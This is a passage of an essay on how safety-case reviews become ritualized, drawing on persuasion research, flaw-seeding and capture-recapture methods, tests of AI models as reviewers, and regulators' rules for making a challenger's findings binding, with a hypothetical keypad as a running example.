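Inoculation may work on disputed beliefs as well as truisms, which matters here because engineers argue about safety claims for a living. *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion* (Quereshi and Strauss, 1980) tested this by having people defend a position in a group discussion, which is much more like a review meeting than reading an essay is. The results favoured the hypothesis that defending the position would inoculate them. Some safety claims also become truisms within a team. Most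 of the people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case took it for granted that the aircraft was safe, and people get little practice at defending a belief they take for granted.

The students who resisted McGuire's attacks were usually right to, because the attacks were propaganda he had written for the experiment. But inoculation works whether or not the belief is true. An author who has answered twenty weak objections may defend a false claim as stubbornly as a true one, so the approver can't learn much from how firmly the author defends it.

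### When resisting an argument makes people surer

A person can keep the same opinion and become more or less certain of it. *Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Petty, 2004) describes experiments on this that the two researchers published in 2002. Undergraduates read the same proposal, that students at their university should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate, and listed arguments against it. The researchers told some students that the proposal contained the strongest arguments the university could muster, and others that its arguments were weak. A control group read an unrelated article.

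All three groups had about the same opinion of the exam afterwards. Certainty averaged 5.10 in the control group, 6.16 among students who believed they had resisted strong arguments, and 4.33 among those who thought the arguments were weak. The difference between the last group and the control group was not reliable. In a second experiment, the averages were 4.83, 5.39 and 4.78, in the same order.

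Tormala and Petty think people reason roughly like this: "That was a good argument and it didn't change my mind, so I'm probably right." This reasoning is sensible, and close to the rule that surviving a challenge deserves credit according to the challenge's power to expose an error. People go wrong when they misjudge that power. In these experiments, they judged it from a label that had no connection with the arguments.

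Answering weak objections shouldn't make people surer if they can see that the objections are weak. The danger is weak objections that seem strong, for example because a distinguished expert raised them or someone marked them "major" in the log.

Students' certainty also rose only if they believed that they had resisted the argument. In later experiments, certainty rose only when the argument came from a source with high expertise, and mainly when people thought about it carefully. Safety reviews would often meet these conditions, since the challengers are experts and authors have to think about their replies.

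Certainty can also fall, as it did in another experiment where a computer told students that their counterarguments were strong or weak, regardless of what they had written. Students who were told their counterarguments were weak kept their opinion but became less certain of it. Those who were told theirs were strong stayed at about 7 on a 9-point certainty scale, perhaps because they had little room to rise. A safety-case author who hears that a reply was poor may therefore become less confident even if the claim stands. If the log records every reply as accepted, the author never gets that information.

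Rucker and Petty found that people who tried and failed to argue against a very convincing message were more certain of their new opinion than people who had changed their minds through more objective thinking. An author who tries and fails to rebut a decisive objection might therefore become its best advocate. That would be one benefit of letting authors argue back, as long as the challenger can win.

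*Resistance and Persuasion*, the book that contains Tormala and Petty's chapter, also has some evidence that weak opposition can weaken people's attitudes. Fuegen and Brehm showed meat eaters photographs of slaughtered chickens at three levels of vividness. Enjoyment of chicken was higher after the moderately vivid picture than after the dullest one or no picture, and lower again after the most vivid. Other parts of the analysis relied on groups of three to seven people, and the researchers say those data can hardly be called convincing. Nobody in the study had to answer an objection, but the result fits the idea that people resist a challenge only when it looks like a real threat.

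*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) reports experiments that compared refuting an attack with defending one's own position. In the first, 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients read three arguments against them, labelled either strong or weak. The students wrote down their thoughts, and a computer then gave everyone 9 out of 10, either for refuting the message or for supporting their own opinion. Students who thought they had refuted the message were more certain of their opinion when the arguments were labelled strong than when they were labelled weak (7.00 against 6.12). For those who thought they had supported their own opinion, the label made no reliable difference.

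A second experiment, with 287 students and a different topic, found a smaller gap of 6.93 against 6.38. The paper reports the same standardised effect of 0.53 for both experiments, but the averages in the second imply about 0.34. Neither experiment had a group that read no message, so they can't show whether the "strong" label raised certainty or the "weak" one lowered it. They do show that certainty may depend little on what people wrote, since the computer's score wasn't based on it. A review log in which every objection is marked "closed" gives authors rather similar feedback.

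Greater certainty can also affect what people intend to do and how they respond to later arguments. In Tormala and Petty's second experiment, the correlation between students' opinions and how they intended to vote was 0.89 among those who had resisted "strong" arguments and 0.68 in the control group. In a further experiment, students who had resisted a "strong" message barely changed their opinions when they read a second one with new arguments. But *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, and disputes that it always makes the attitude more durable. An approver who is surer after a review may therefore not always be harder to persuade.

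### What an approver sees

Approvers usually read that other people have answered objections, so the experiments on resisting an argument apply less directly to them than to authors, who answer objections themselves. Rucker, Petty and Briñol's 2008 work on two-sided messages is closer to the approvers' situation. Kellogg Insight's *What's in a Message Frame?* (2009) describes the five experiments in that work, which used descriptions of products such as a bike, a toothpaste and a pain reliever. All participants got equivalent information, but one version made it clear that the writer had considered both good and bad points.

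People who read that version liked the product no better, but they were more certain of their opinion. In one experiment they were also more willing to buy it. The researchers think this happened because readers worried less about missing bad news. If the writer had evidently looked for drawbacks and listed only a few minor ones, or none, readers inferred that there probably weren't many others.

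An approver who reads a log of objections and responses may infer that few serious faults remain, since the challenger has evidently looked for faults and those listed have answers. That inference is correct if the challenger was good but not if the challenger had three days to review 300 pages, and the log may look the same in both cases.

Suppose an approver sees only the summary "42 objections raised, 9 major, all closed" on a slide. It gives the impression that somebody considered both sides and that some objections were strong, but it doesn't show any of them. An approver who reads the nine major objections may notice that four are about formatting. Tormala and Petty's results suggest that this approver would gain little or no certainty from those four, so showing approvers the full objections is probably safer than summarising them.

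Nobody in these experiments was an approver who had read dozens of safety cases and knew that authors want theirs accepted. Experience might make such an approver more suspicious of a tidy log than a student is of a toothpaste advertisement. But Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, worries that poorly supported opinions can leave decision makers more confident in an analysis than the technical experts who produced it. He also thinks it plausible that people anchor on an early opinion and revise it too little when they get new evidence. He bases both concerns on his experience and the psychology of judgment, and presents no new data.

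### Does it matter whether the challenger means it?

Many organisations ask somebody to play devil's advocate, and one might expect the role to protect against this. In two studies published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people playing that role with people who really disagreed.

One study compared an authentic dissenter, a devil's advocate and no dissent. According to the abstract, quoted in the blog post *Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?*, the authentic dissenter prompted a larger share of original thoughts, more consideration of the opposite position and more direct attitude change. The devil's advocate led people to think of further support for the view they already held. In a safety review, an author challenged by someone obviously playing a part might likewise leave with more reasons to believe the keypad is safe.

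People in that study did not know what the devil's advocate really believed, which might have explained the weak effect. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore tested three versions: the advocate's real opinion was unknown, known to match the assigned position, or known to contradict it. Authentic dissent beat all three on the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed. Even an advocate known to agree with the assigned position did worse than a real dissenter, so playing a role seems to weaken a challenge even when the person believes in it. However, this second study tested the quality of solutions, and the finding that role-play strengthens people's first view comes from the first study.

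Devil's advocates look better when the alternative is no challenge at all. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis (cited in Nemeth and Goncalo 2004, *Influence and Persuasion in Small Groups*) favoured devil's advocacy over unchallenged expert advice. This is consistent with Nemeth's result, since devil's advocacy can be better than no challenge but still worse than a real opponent. If an organisation's staff all agree, it may have only the choice between a role-player and no challenger, and then the role-player is probably worth having.

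Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan built on different assumptions. They gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. The better assumptions are encouraging for safety cases, where the decisive fault is often an unexamined assumption. But when members tended to think in less complex ways, devil's advocacy led to poorer recommendations and less equal participation than in the other groups.

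Some of the best evidence that applies to safety reviews comes from Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, because they studied 201 employees and managers instead of students. They formed groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or disagreed, and told some groups to use a devil's advocate. They measured whether each group mostly looked for information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence helped explain the difference, which fits the idea that groups stop looking for contrary evidence once they feel sure.

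In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several decisions and measured whether they kept backing a losing one. Groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate did this less. The formal role may have given a member who already had doubts permission to voice them, though the experiment didn't establish that.

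These studies used different comparisons and measured different outcomes. Schwenk compared devil's advocacy with unchallenged advice, while Nemeth compared it with real dissent. Stone and colleagues judged the quality of assumptions and recommendations, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues examined the search for information, and Greitemeyer and colleagues examined whether groups persisted with a failing choice. A devil's advocate could improve a group's assumptions and still leave it looking mainly for supporting evidence. For a safety case, the search for information is probably the most important of these outcomes, because a fault that isn't in the documents will only be found if somebody looks for it.

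An organisation choosing a challenger should therefore first look for somebody who already doubts the claim. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) studied 135 groups of three and found that dissent improved decisions when each member held information that the others lacked. This is often true in a review, where the author knows the design, the challenger knows the method and a nurse knows how people really use the keypad.

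If nobody has doubts, the role-player needs to do serious work. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommends spending several days writing out why a decision is wrong, then facing questions about it. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to authentic dissent as an organisation can get without a real dissenter. The approver would also learn more from this than from a list of comments, because even if the challenger failed to build a strong case against the keypad, they would at least have spent days trying.

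### An experiment with safety reviewers

Strigini wrote in 2004 that people who recommend ways of building safety cases understand too little about how psychology and organisations affect these cases. He called for research on how often the cases prove accurate and which mistakes matter. The experiments in this section can't answer those questions, because no participant judged a safety case.

A direct test could use the keypad. Researchers would write a short safety case with a hidden fault, such as usage logs that cover only trained staff, and divide professional reviewers at random into four groups:

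- One group reads the safety case with no review log.
- Another also reads twenty easy objections and their answers in full.
- Another sees only a summary saying that the author has answered twenty major objections.
- The last group answers the twenty objections itself, as an author would.

Everyone would estimate the probability that the markings are clear at three points: after reading the case, after the log or the answers, and after hearing the decisive objection about untrained staff. The twenty exchanges contain no evidence about the markings, so any rise at the second point beyond that in the group with no log is unwarranted. If the certainty effect applies to reviewers, it should be larger for those who saw the summary than for those who read the objections. If inoculation applies, the people who wrote the answers should change their estimates least after hearing the decisive objection.

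The researchers would also need a version of the safety case without the fault, and an equally forceful objection that is wrong. Otherwise they couldn't tell a reviewer who resists bad arguments from one who resists all arguments. They should record whether each reviewer would approve the keypad, since a reviewer might feel surer and still make the same decision.

The experiment would need about 100 safety professionals in each group, or 400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two groups. Having each reviewer judge several short cases with different kinds of log would reduce that number. If no group's confidence rose more than it should have and all the reviewers responded properly to the decisive objection, inoculation and misplaced certainty would be poor explanations for ritualized challenge, and researchers would do better to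 look at contracts, deadlines and workload.

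## How can one tell whether a challenge was real?

The review log is the easiest place to start because it already exists. But it contains only the objections that somebody raised, so it can't show whether the challenger missed the decisive one. Finding that out requires testing the review itself, for example by planting flaws in the safety case and counting how many the challenger finds.

### A log of 40 comments

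Suppose the keypad's safety case has been through an eight-week review. The author tells the approver that 24 of the challenger's 40 comments, or 60%, led to changes.

The approver reads the log and finds that 22 of the comments were editorial, about spelling, numbering and layout. The author accepted 21 of them. The other 18 were substantive and questioned the claim, the evidence or the reasoning. In response to three of these, the author narrowed a claim, added a trial to the evidence and limited the keypad to well-lit rooms. The author refuted five more with evidence that a reader can check, and a named manager openly accepted two as risks. The remaining eight got replies such as "noted" or "the trial followed the approved protocol".

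| Measure | This log | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive comments that changed the claim, the evidence, the system or its limits of use | 3 of 18 | The case was already good |
| Editorial comments | 22 of 40 | The challenger also proofread the document |
| Substantive comments dismissed without a reason anyone can check | 8 of 18 | The author explained in a meeting and nobody wrote it down |
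| Who closed those eight | The author closed seven | The challenger agreed by phone |
| Substantive comments closed in the last two days before the approval meeting | 11 of 18, including seven of the eight | The team held one meeting to go through everything |
| The same objection returning | Three of the eight raise the same doubt about untrained staff | Three reviewers thought of it separately |

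Each explanation is plausible, but they concern the same few comments. Most of the eight lack a reason and were closed by the author at the last minute. The explanation for the returning objection isn't reassuring, because a doubt that occurs to three people separately deserves more attention than one that occurs to a single person. The eight comments contain six different doubts. Before deciding, the approver could ask for written answers to those six, which is much less work than repeating the review.

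The 17% figure (3 of 18) is less useful for ranking reviews. With so few comments, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 41%, so a review in which 6 of 18 comments changed something may be no better. A large share of editorial comments may also be the author's fault. *LLMs as Judges* warns that reviewers who have to search for the argument in hundreds of pages may comment mainly on presentation.

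### Defeater Cards

*Defeater Cards* proposes a standard form for each objection, organised around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. It lists 16 criteria for good records, drawn from 46 papers and from its authors' experience of building safety cases. Three of them apply directly to the keypad log. One is to record the rationale whenever somebody raises, prioritises or dismisses an objection, which would leave eight conspicuous blanks in the log. Another is to preserve the whole exchange, including rejected arguments, so the approver could see that a question about untrained staff got an answer about the protocol. The third is to track each objection's status and the decisions about it from one round of review to the next, which would make it easier to notice that three of the comments are the same.

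A completed card in the paper shows how this can help. The objection is that a drone's sensors sometimes disagree, so the drone may fail to avoid another aircraft. The proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. A careful reader can see that this would help with glare but not with radar clutter, which the card also gives as a cause. The card lists the objection as open and mentions remaining risks, whereas an entry reading "mitigation added, closed" would have hidden the gap.

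Someone can also fill in a card perfectly without learning anything. *Defeater Cards* calls this risk "defeater hacking", which means leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including objections to make a safety case look robust. The keypad's author could produce twenty flawless cards about minor points. The paper suggests setting formal criteria for completeness, automatically searching logs and past failures for objections, and using outside assessors, but it doesn't test any of these.

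The paper validates its approach with two case studies, the drone and a molecular program built from DNA, and leaves user studies to future work. So nobody has yet shown that challengers would fill in the cards properly under a deadline, or that approvers who read them would make better decisions.

### Planting flaws

Seeding directly measures how likely a challenger is to detect a flaw. Before the review, someone outside it alters a copy of the safety case, for instance by deleting the statement that the usage logs cover only trained staff. The challenger doesn't know where the alterations are.

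If the challenger finds three of ten planted flaws, the estimated detection rate for flaws of that kind is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. That interval is too wide to distinguish a poor review from a fair one, but the result is enough to rule out an excellent one. A challenger who catches 80% of such flaws would find three or fewer of the ten less than once in 1,000 reviews.

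The detection rate for planted flaws also gives a rough estimate of how many real flaws remain. If the same challenger finds six real flaws, and real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there are probably about 20 in all. Given the interval for the detection rate, the total could be anywhere from 9 to 90.

Real flaws may well be harder to find than planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI systems that review research papers, using contradictions that a language model had written into the papers. Every system did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones, so the detection rate for planted flaws is probably higher than the rate for real ones.

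Making planted flaws hard enough to find takes some effort. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The first attempt failed because the errors were so basic that the AI models found them too easily. Better errors came from deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. In the final version, the best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

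Airports have a well-established version of this method, called threat image projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of real bags, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was fictional and records whether the screener spotted it. The method also gives screeners practice with targets they would otherwise almost never see.

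Screeners look at so many bags that their employers can measure each person's performance. A challenger may review only four safety cases a year, but an organisation that has ten such challengers and plants two flaws in each case gets 80 results a year. A 30% detection rate would then have an interval of roughly 20% to 41%. An approver could use this to judge how far to trust the organisation's reviews in general, though it would be of little use for judging any one challenger.

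If an organisation seeds a safety case with flaws, somebody has to keep a sealed list of them and remove every one before the approver reads the case. Seeding mostly tests whether challengers find flaws, not what happens to their objections, because authors will recognise changes to their own text. To test both, the organisation could plant a flaw in evidence that the author receives from elsewhere, such as a usage log with a month missing, and see whether the challenger notices the gap and whether the author manages to explain it away.

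### Finding realistic flaws

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, offer a good source of flaws to plant. Two of them read three real safety cases and found fallacies in each. They then combined what they had seen with five general catalogues of bad reasoning to produce a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups. Several would fit the keypad:

- **Unrepresentative sample:** the case cites the usage logs without mentioning that every user had been trained.
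- **Fallacious composition:** each key is clear on its own, so the keypad is clear, although two neighbouring keys look alike.
- **Arguing from ignorance:** nobody has reported any confusion, but there is no sign that anyone looked for it.
- **Oversimplification:** the trial used an on-screen model of the keypad, and the case doesn't show that the model matches the real one.

These are mistakes an honest author might make. Greenwell and colleagues left out fallacies that involve deception because they assumed safety arguments don't contain them. A challenger who does well on this list might therefore miss something an author has tried to hide, as BAE Systems tried to hide the Nimrod's open hazards.

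### Comparing two reviewers

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates how many flaws remain and doesn't require planting any. Suppose Asha finds 12 flaws in the safety case and Ben, working separately, finds 10, with 4 on both lists. Asha found 4 of Ben's 10, or 40%. If her 12 are also 40% of all the flaws, there are 30 in total. Together they found 18, so about 12 remain.

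The calculation assumes that Asha is no more likely to find a flaw Ben found than one he missed. In practice, reviewers share blind spots. Suppose a case has 50 of the obvious errors described earlier, which any reviewer catches 80% of the time, and 50 of the obscure ones, which any reviewer catches 20% of the time. Asha and Ben would each find 50 on average, with 34 in common, so together they would find 66. The formula gives a total of about 74, which implies that about 8 remain, when there are really 34. Flaws that neither could ever find wouldn't affect the estimate. Litvak had planted the seven errors that every system missed, and would not otherwise have known about them.

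The estimate can also be too high if reviewers look for different things, since they will then have few flaws in common. Greenwell and colleagues' own reviews show how unstable it can be. In a safety case for letting aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, one reviewer found 15 fallacies and the other 18, with four in common, which gives an estimate of about 68 in total. But 15 of the 29 fallacies they found between them were instances of the same bad inference. One reviewer marked every instance, while the other marked the first few and ignored the rest. If the inference counts as a single flaw, the reviewers found 12 and 4, with one in common, and the estimate falls to 48. A second flaw in common would have halved that to 24.

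With numbers this small, a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking for flaws, but a low one is poor evidence that the safety case has almost none.

A blind second review is useful even without the arithmetic. The organisation gives the case to another challenger who hasn't seen the log and checks whether they raise anything decisive that the original review missed. A quicker version uses only the objections that didn't change anything. For the keypad, an outsider would read those 15 objections and the author's replies, with the dispositions hidden, and judge whether each reply answers its objection. The organisation could mix in a few replies to other objections, to catch an outsider who accepts everything.

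### Deciding beforehand what would stop approval

Before the review starts, the approver can write down what would make them refuse. For the keypad, this might be an error rate above 1 in 1,000 keystrokes among new staff, or usage logs that leave out a group of intended users. If the review finds either problem and the approver signs anyway, they have to explain what changed their mind. If the approver can't think of any finding that would stop approval, the review may not be a real challenge.

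The statement can't list every possible flaw, and the decisive one may be unexpected, so the statement should also include a general condition, such as any flaw that breaks the link between the logs and the claim. The statement mainly helps by making it harder to lower the standard later, as NASA did when it judged new foam damage against old damage instead of its own design rule.

A plan can also set how rigorous the review will be. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) advises independent safety assessors to decide this in advance and revise it as they learn more. It warns against basing the decision on the risk stated in the safety case, because a case with serious errors might state a tiny risk, get a light review, and keep its errors. The guidance also recognises that bad findings may arrive when there is very little time to change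 anything, which is when an approver will most want to relax the standard.

### Can AI models do the challenging?

An AI model is an obvious candidate for a blind second review because it can read a safety case in minutes and has no contract at stake. Litvak's best system cost about 30 cents a paper. However, it is hard to know how good an AI model's objections are.

In an early test, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gave GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model, the claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. The model's objections fully matched more than half of the 123 that people had already written, and partly matched more than a third. The model also suggested five reasonable objections to the drone case that people had missed, including one about birds attacking the drone.

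It missed 17 objections and did especially poorly on those that questioned an unstated assumption, such as that the collider's system was monitoring the right signal. Reviewers of the Boeing 787's battery needed to raise this kind of objection.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works on using language models in this field and concluded that none had shown it works. They pointed out that models may just repeat published examples from their training data. This criticism is fair for the collider test but less so for the battery test, because Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written the battery case. Graydon and Lehman also noted that supervising a model is a different task from reviewing a safety case, and nobody knows how well people do it. They suggested that a checklist of common objections might help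 human reviewers just as much, which researchers could test with few resources.

*LLMs as Judges* had four models, all since superseded, write a total of 960 whole reviews of four assurance cases. The models' average scores were similar, but on individual ratings they mostly agreed no more often than chance would predict. They also made things up. For example, in the case for a painkiller pump, two claims had the same label by mistake, and one model reported that both lacked evidence when only one did. The study had no answer key, so it relied on human ratings of the reviews and couldn't measure how many flaws the models missed.

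More recent tests with planted errors do measure this, though on research papers instead of safety cases. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers that each contained one false finding, result or conclusion, and the best system caught 27% of them. Some of the missed errors appeared in the system's working notes but not in its final review, as when a human challenger notices a problem and doesn't raise it. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro caught 50% of planted errors when it read one document at a time. When it read a large batch together, it caught 2.8% and invented findings.

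Detection rates in these tests range from 3% to 71%, depending on the model, the errors and the amount of text. An organisation therefore can't rely on a figure from somebody else's test, and would have to plant flaws in its own safety cases to find out how well its AI reviewer detects them.

Running the same model again is unlikely to help much. When Litvak ran each of the general-purpose models three times, the repeats found no new errors, but pooling different systems raised the total from 71 to 93.

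The number of comments may be a bigger problem than missed flaws. One of Litvak's systems made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. Many of its other comments may have been right, since the papers presumably had flaws of their own, but Litvak didn't check. If a model makes 200 plausible comments on the keypad's safety case and each takes ten minutes to assess, assessing them all would take 33 hours, which is more than a three-day review allows. The author will have good answers to most of them, so the log could falsely reassure an approver even though nobody tried to mislead anyone.

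Telling good objections from bad ones is hard. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' ratings of how well 171 AI-generated objections explained what was wrong, where and why. The experts' agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the worst case they gave the same rating 56% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 57%. The low agreement is partly because both experts gave most objections the top rating, so their ratings varied little.

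Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to rate objections automatically, using the objections whose ratings the experts agreed on. This might save time, but a specific, well-explained objection can still be trivial. The experts' disagreement is also a reason for caution about the keypad log, because somebody had to decide which 18 comments were substantive. Two people should sort the comments separately and compare their results.

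A sensible way to use AI models is probably to ask several different ones for the one objection most likely to defeat each important claim. A human challenger would then choose which objections to press, and the organisation would leave the rest out of its count of objections.

### Gaming, mature cases and hindsight

People will game any of these measures once their careers depend on the results. If managers reward reviews that change a safety case, authors can leave in a few easy mistakes for the challenger to find. If managers penalise closing objections at the last minute, authors can dismiss them earlier. Planted flaws are harder to game, but challengers may learn to recognise them, or may hunt for them and neglect everything else. Organisations can reduce gaming by checking a random sample of reviews, changing the kinds of flaw they plant and not tying anyone's pay to the results, but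 the measures still won't be safe to use as targets.

Another objection is that a mature safety case should need few changes. SCSC expects a finished argument to resist further reasonable challenge, although it admits that this is never quite true. If the keypad is on its tenth revision, 3 changes from 18 comments may be healthy. An approver can check by asking for the earlier logs, which should show substantial changes if the case matured through criticism, but may show few if everybody always assumed it was sound. Planting flaws avoids this difficulty, since a good challenger should find them however good the rest of the case is.

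Rae and Alexander argue that the mechanisms behind probative blindness are visible only in hindsight, because the people involved sincerely believe at the time that the system is safe. Planting flaws partly solves this problem, since whoever plants a flaw knows in advance that it is there. But someone has to think of the flaw first. If everyone at a battery company believes that a short circuit will stay within one cell, nobody there will plant an argument that wrongly assumes this.

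Accident reports can suggest flaws to plant in a safety case, because they describe ones that capable people failed to imagine or take seriously. For example, the nail test of the Boeing 787's battery took place below the battery's maximum operating temperature. A company that makes keypads could plant a similar flaw by citing a trial that took place only in a quiet office. Its challengers should ask what happens on a busy hospital ward at night.

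## What makes a challenger's findings binding?

A finding is binding if it blocks or limits approval until someone other than the safety case's author accepts its resolution. Most review findings are weaker. For example, if a challenger objects that untrained staff may misread a keypad and nobody acts on the objection, a binding finding would hold the keypad back from sale, whereas a weaker one would let it go on sale as planned.

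The table lists six arrangements from weakest to strongest. Only the last two make a finding binding.

| Arrangement | Who bears the burden | What happens if nobody acts | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The challenger has to persuade the author | The system goes into use | Ignore the advice |
| Duty to reply | The author has to write an answer | The missing reply goes on record, but the system still goes into use | Write an empty answer |
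| Duty to report rejected advice | The author has to justify the rejection to a higher body | The system goes into use, and the author has broken a rule | Call the advice something else, or accept it and do nothing |
| Closure only by the challenger | The author has to satisfy the challenger | The objection stays open, but the system may go into use | Wait for the challenger to give up |
| Hold | The author has to satisfy someone else before the system goes into use | The system stays out of use | Reclassify the objection so that the hold doesn't apply |
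| Veto | The challenger has to decide to refuse | The system may go into use | Choose a mild challenger |

### Advice and the duty to reply

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The board finished its investigation in early 2026 and made 50 recommendations. Six months later it credited Congress with taking significant steps, but complained that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps".

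The same adviser, writing about the same accident, got action one year and complained of delay the next. It had advantages few challengers of safety cases have, including 67 deaths to point to and a three-day public hearing. A consultant who reviews a keypad before launch has no accident to cite and usually can't publish anything.

A duty to reply puts a little of the burden on the recipient. US law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing and state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. But a department can answer every recommendation and change very little. According to a journalism centre's count reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), the Federal Railroad Administration, which is part of the department, had acted on 5 of 81 NTSB recommendations.

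The duty to respond is useful mainly because it can put a failure to answer on record. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) can close a recommendation as "unacceptable action/no response received" if the recipient hasn't answered within 270 days, and anyone who looks up the recommendation can then see that they never replied. In an ordinary review log, silence usually helps the author, because the challenger moves on and the comment lapses. The CSB's rule doesn't help with an answer like "the trial followed the approved protocol", which counts as a reply.

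### Reporting rejected advice

British nuclear sites have a stronger rule. Condition 13 of the standard site licence requires each licensee to set up a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of them independent of the licensee's operation. If the licensee intends to reject all or part of the committee's advice, it must tell the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) as soon as practicable and give its reasons. It must also send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*, which sets out the condition, dates from March 2026 and is due for review in October 2027.

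The condition covers advice rejected "in part", so a licensee can't accept the easy half of a recommendation and keep quiet about the rest. It also covers the intention to reject advice, which gives ONR a chance to step in before the licensee does anything irreversible. A licensee who wants to ignore the committee has to defend that decision to ONR, which can shut the site.

The committee itself cannot stop anything. ONR insists that it should be purely advisory and that nobody should require it to agree, endorse or approve. The committee can still advise that a safety case is inadequate and recommend that the licensee reject it.

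The easiest way to avoid the reporting duty is to decide that the committee didn't give "advice". Under ONR's guidance, a comment counts as advice only if ignoring it could significantly harm nuclear safety or lead to a breach of the licence. Anything else goes in the minutes as a "point", which the licensee can reject without telling ONR. The distinction is sensible, since ONR doesn't want a letter about every disputed paragraph. But somebody has to decide whether "the logs cover only trained staff" is advice or a point, and they will usually be under pressure to call it a point. ONR receives the minutes anyway, so an inspector who reads them closely can spot a serious objection mislabelled as a point.

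A licensee could also submit a paper "for information", because the committee isn't asked for advice on such papers and gives none. To limit this, ONR expects the licensee to show the committee its schedule of which papers are for advice and which are for information. The licensee could also accept advice and never carry it out, since the duty covers only rejected advice. ONR does expect the licensee to summarise the advice and its decisions in an annual review, which should make it easier to notice when accepted advice hasn't been carried out.

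In the United States, the challenger does some of the reporting. Under a statute reprinted by PolicyRisk, the NTSB must send Congress an annual list of the recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation or the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable, with any explanation from either side. A reporting duty is harder to evade when the challenger carries it out, because the recipient doesn't decide what counts as a rejection. But the list omits recommendations to manufacturers, airlines and state governments.

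A related arrangement lets one dissenter take an objection up the hierarchy. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviewed it, a senior manager made a decision, and the employee could appeal. Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed one in 2013. He argued that the plant should not run until its owner showed it could withstand shaking from nearby faults. The commission rejected his opinion and his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running throughout.

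The burden was on Peck to persuade his own employer, and the plant could continue operating until he did. He may have been wrong, so the case doesn't show that the procedure failed.

### Only the challenger can close an objection

An NTSB recommendation stays open until the NTSB decides that the recipient has done enough, as the archived page *NTSB Recommendations* explains. The recipient can disagree or propose something else, but it can't mark the recommendation as closed. NTSB's *Status Explanation* lists several kinds of closure. Applied to the challenger's objection about untrained staff, five of them would look like this:

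| Kind of closure | What it would mean for the keypad |
|---|---|
| Acceptable action | The manufacturer runs a trial with untrained staff, as the challenger asked |
| Acceptable alternate action | The manufacturer relabels the confusing keys instead |
| Reconsidered | The manufacturer shows that half the people in the logs were untrained, and the challenger agrees that the objection was wrong |
| Unacceptable action | The manufacturer refuses, and the challenger decides that further argument is pointless |
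| Unacceptable action, no response | The manufacturer never replies |

An ordinary log would record all five as "closed". These categories distinguish a fixed fault from a refuted objection and from a challenger who gave up, and they add only a few words to a database. An organisation could adopt them without giving challengers any new power to stop a launch, and an approver would know at once which closures to ask about.

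On 4 September 2022, a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board. The NTSB found that part of the mechanism that adjusts the tail had unscrewed in flight because a lock ring was missing. In response to three recommendations, the manufacturer told mechanics to replace the ring whenever they take the mechanism apart, warned operators about unapproved seals that made assembly harder, and rewrote the assembly instructions. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that the board judged that these changes dealt with the problem and closed all three recommendations on 15 April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash. An open recommendation does not by itself ground an aircraft.

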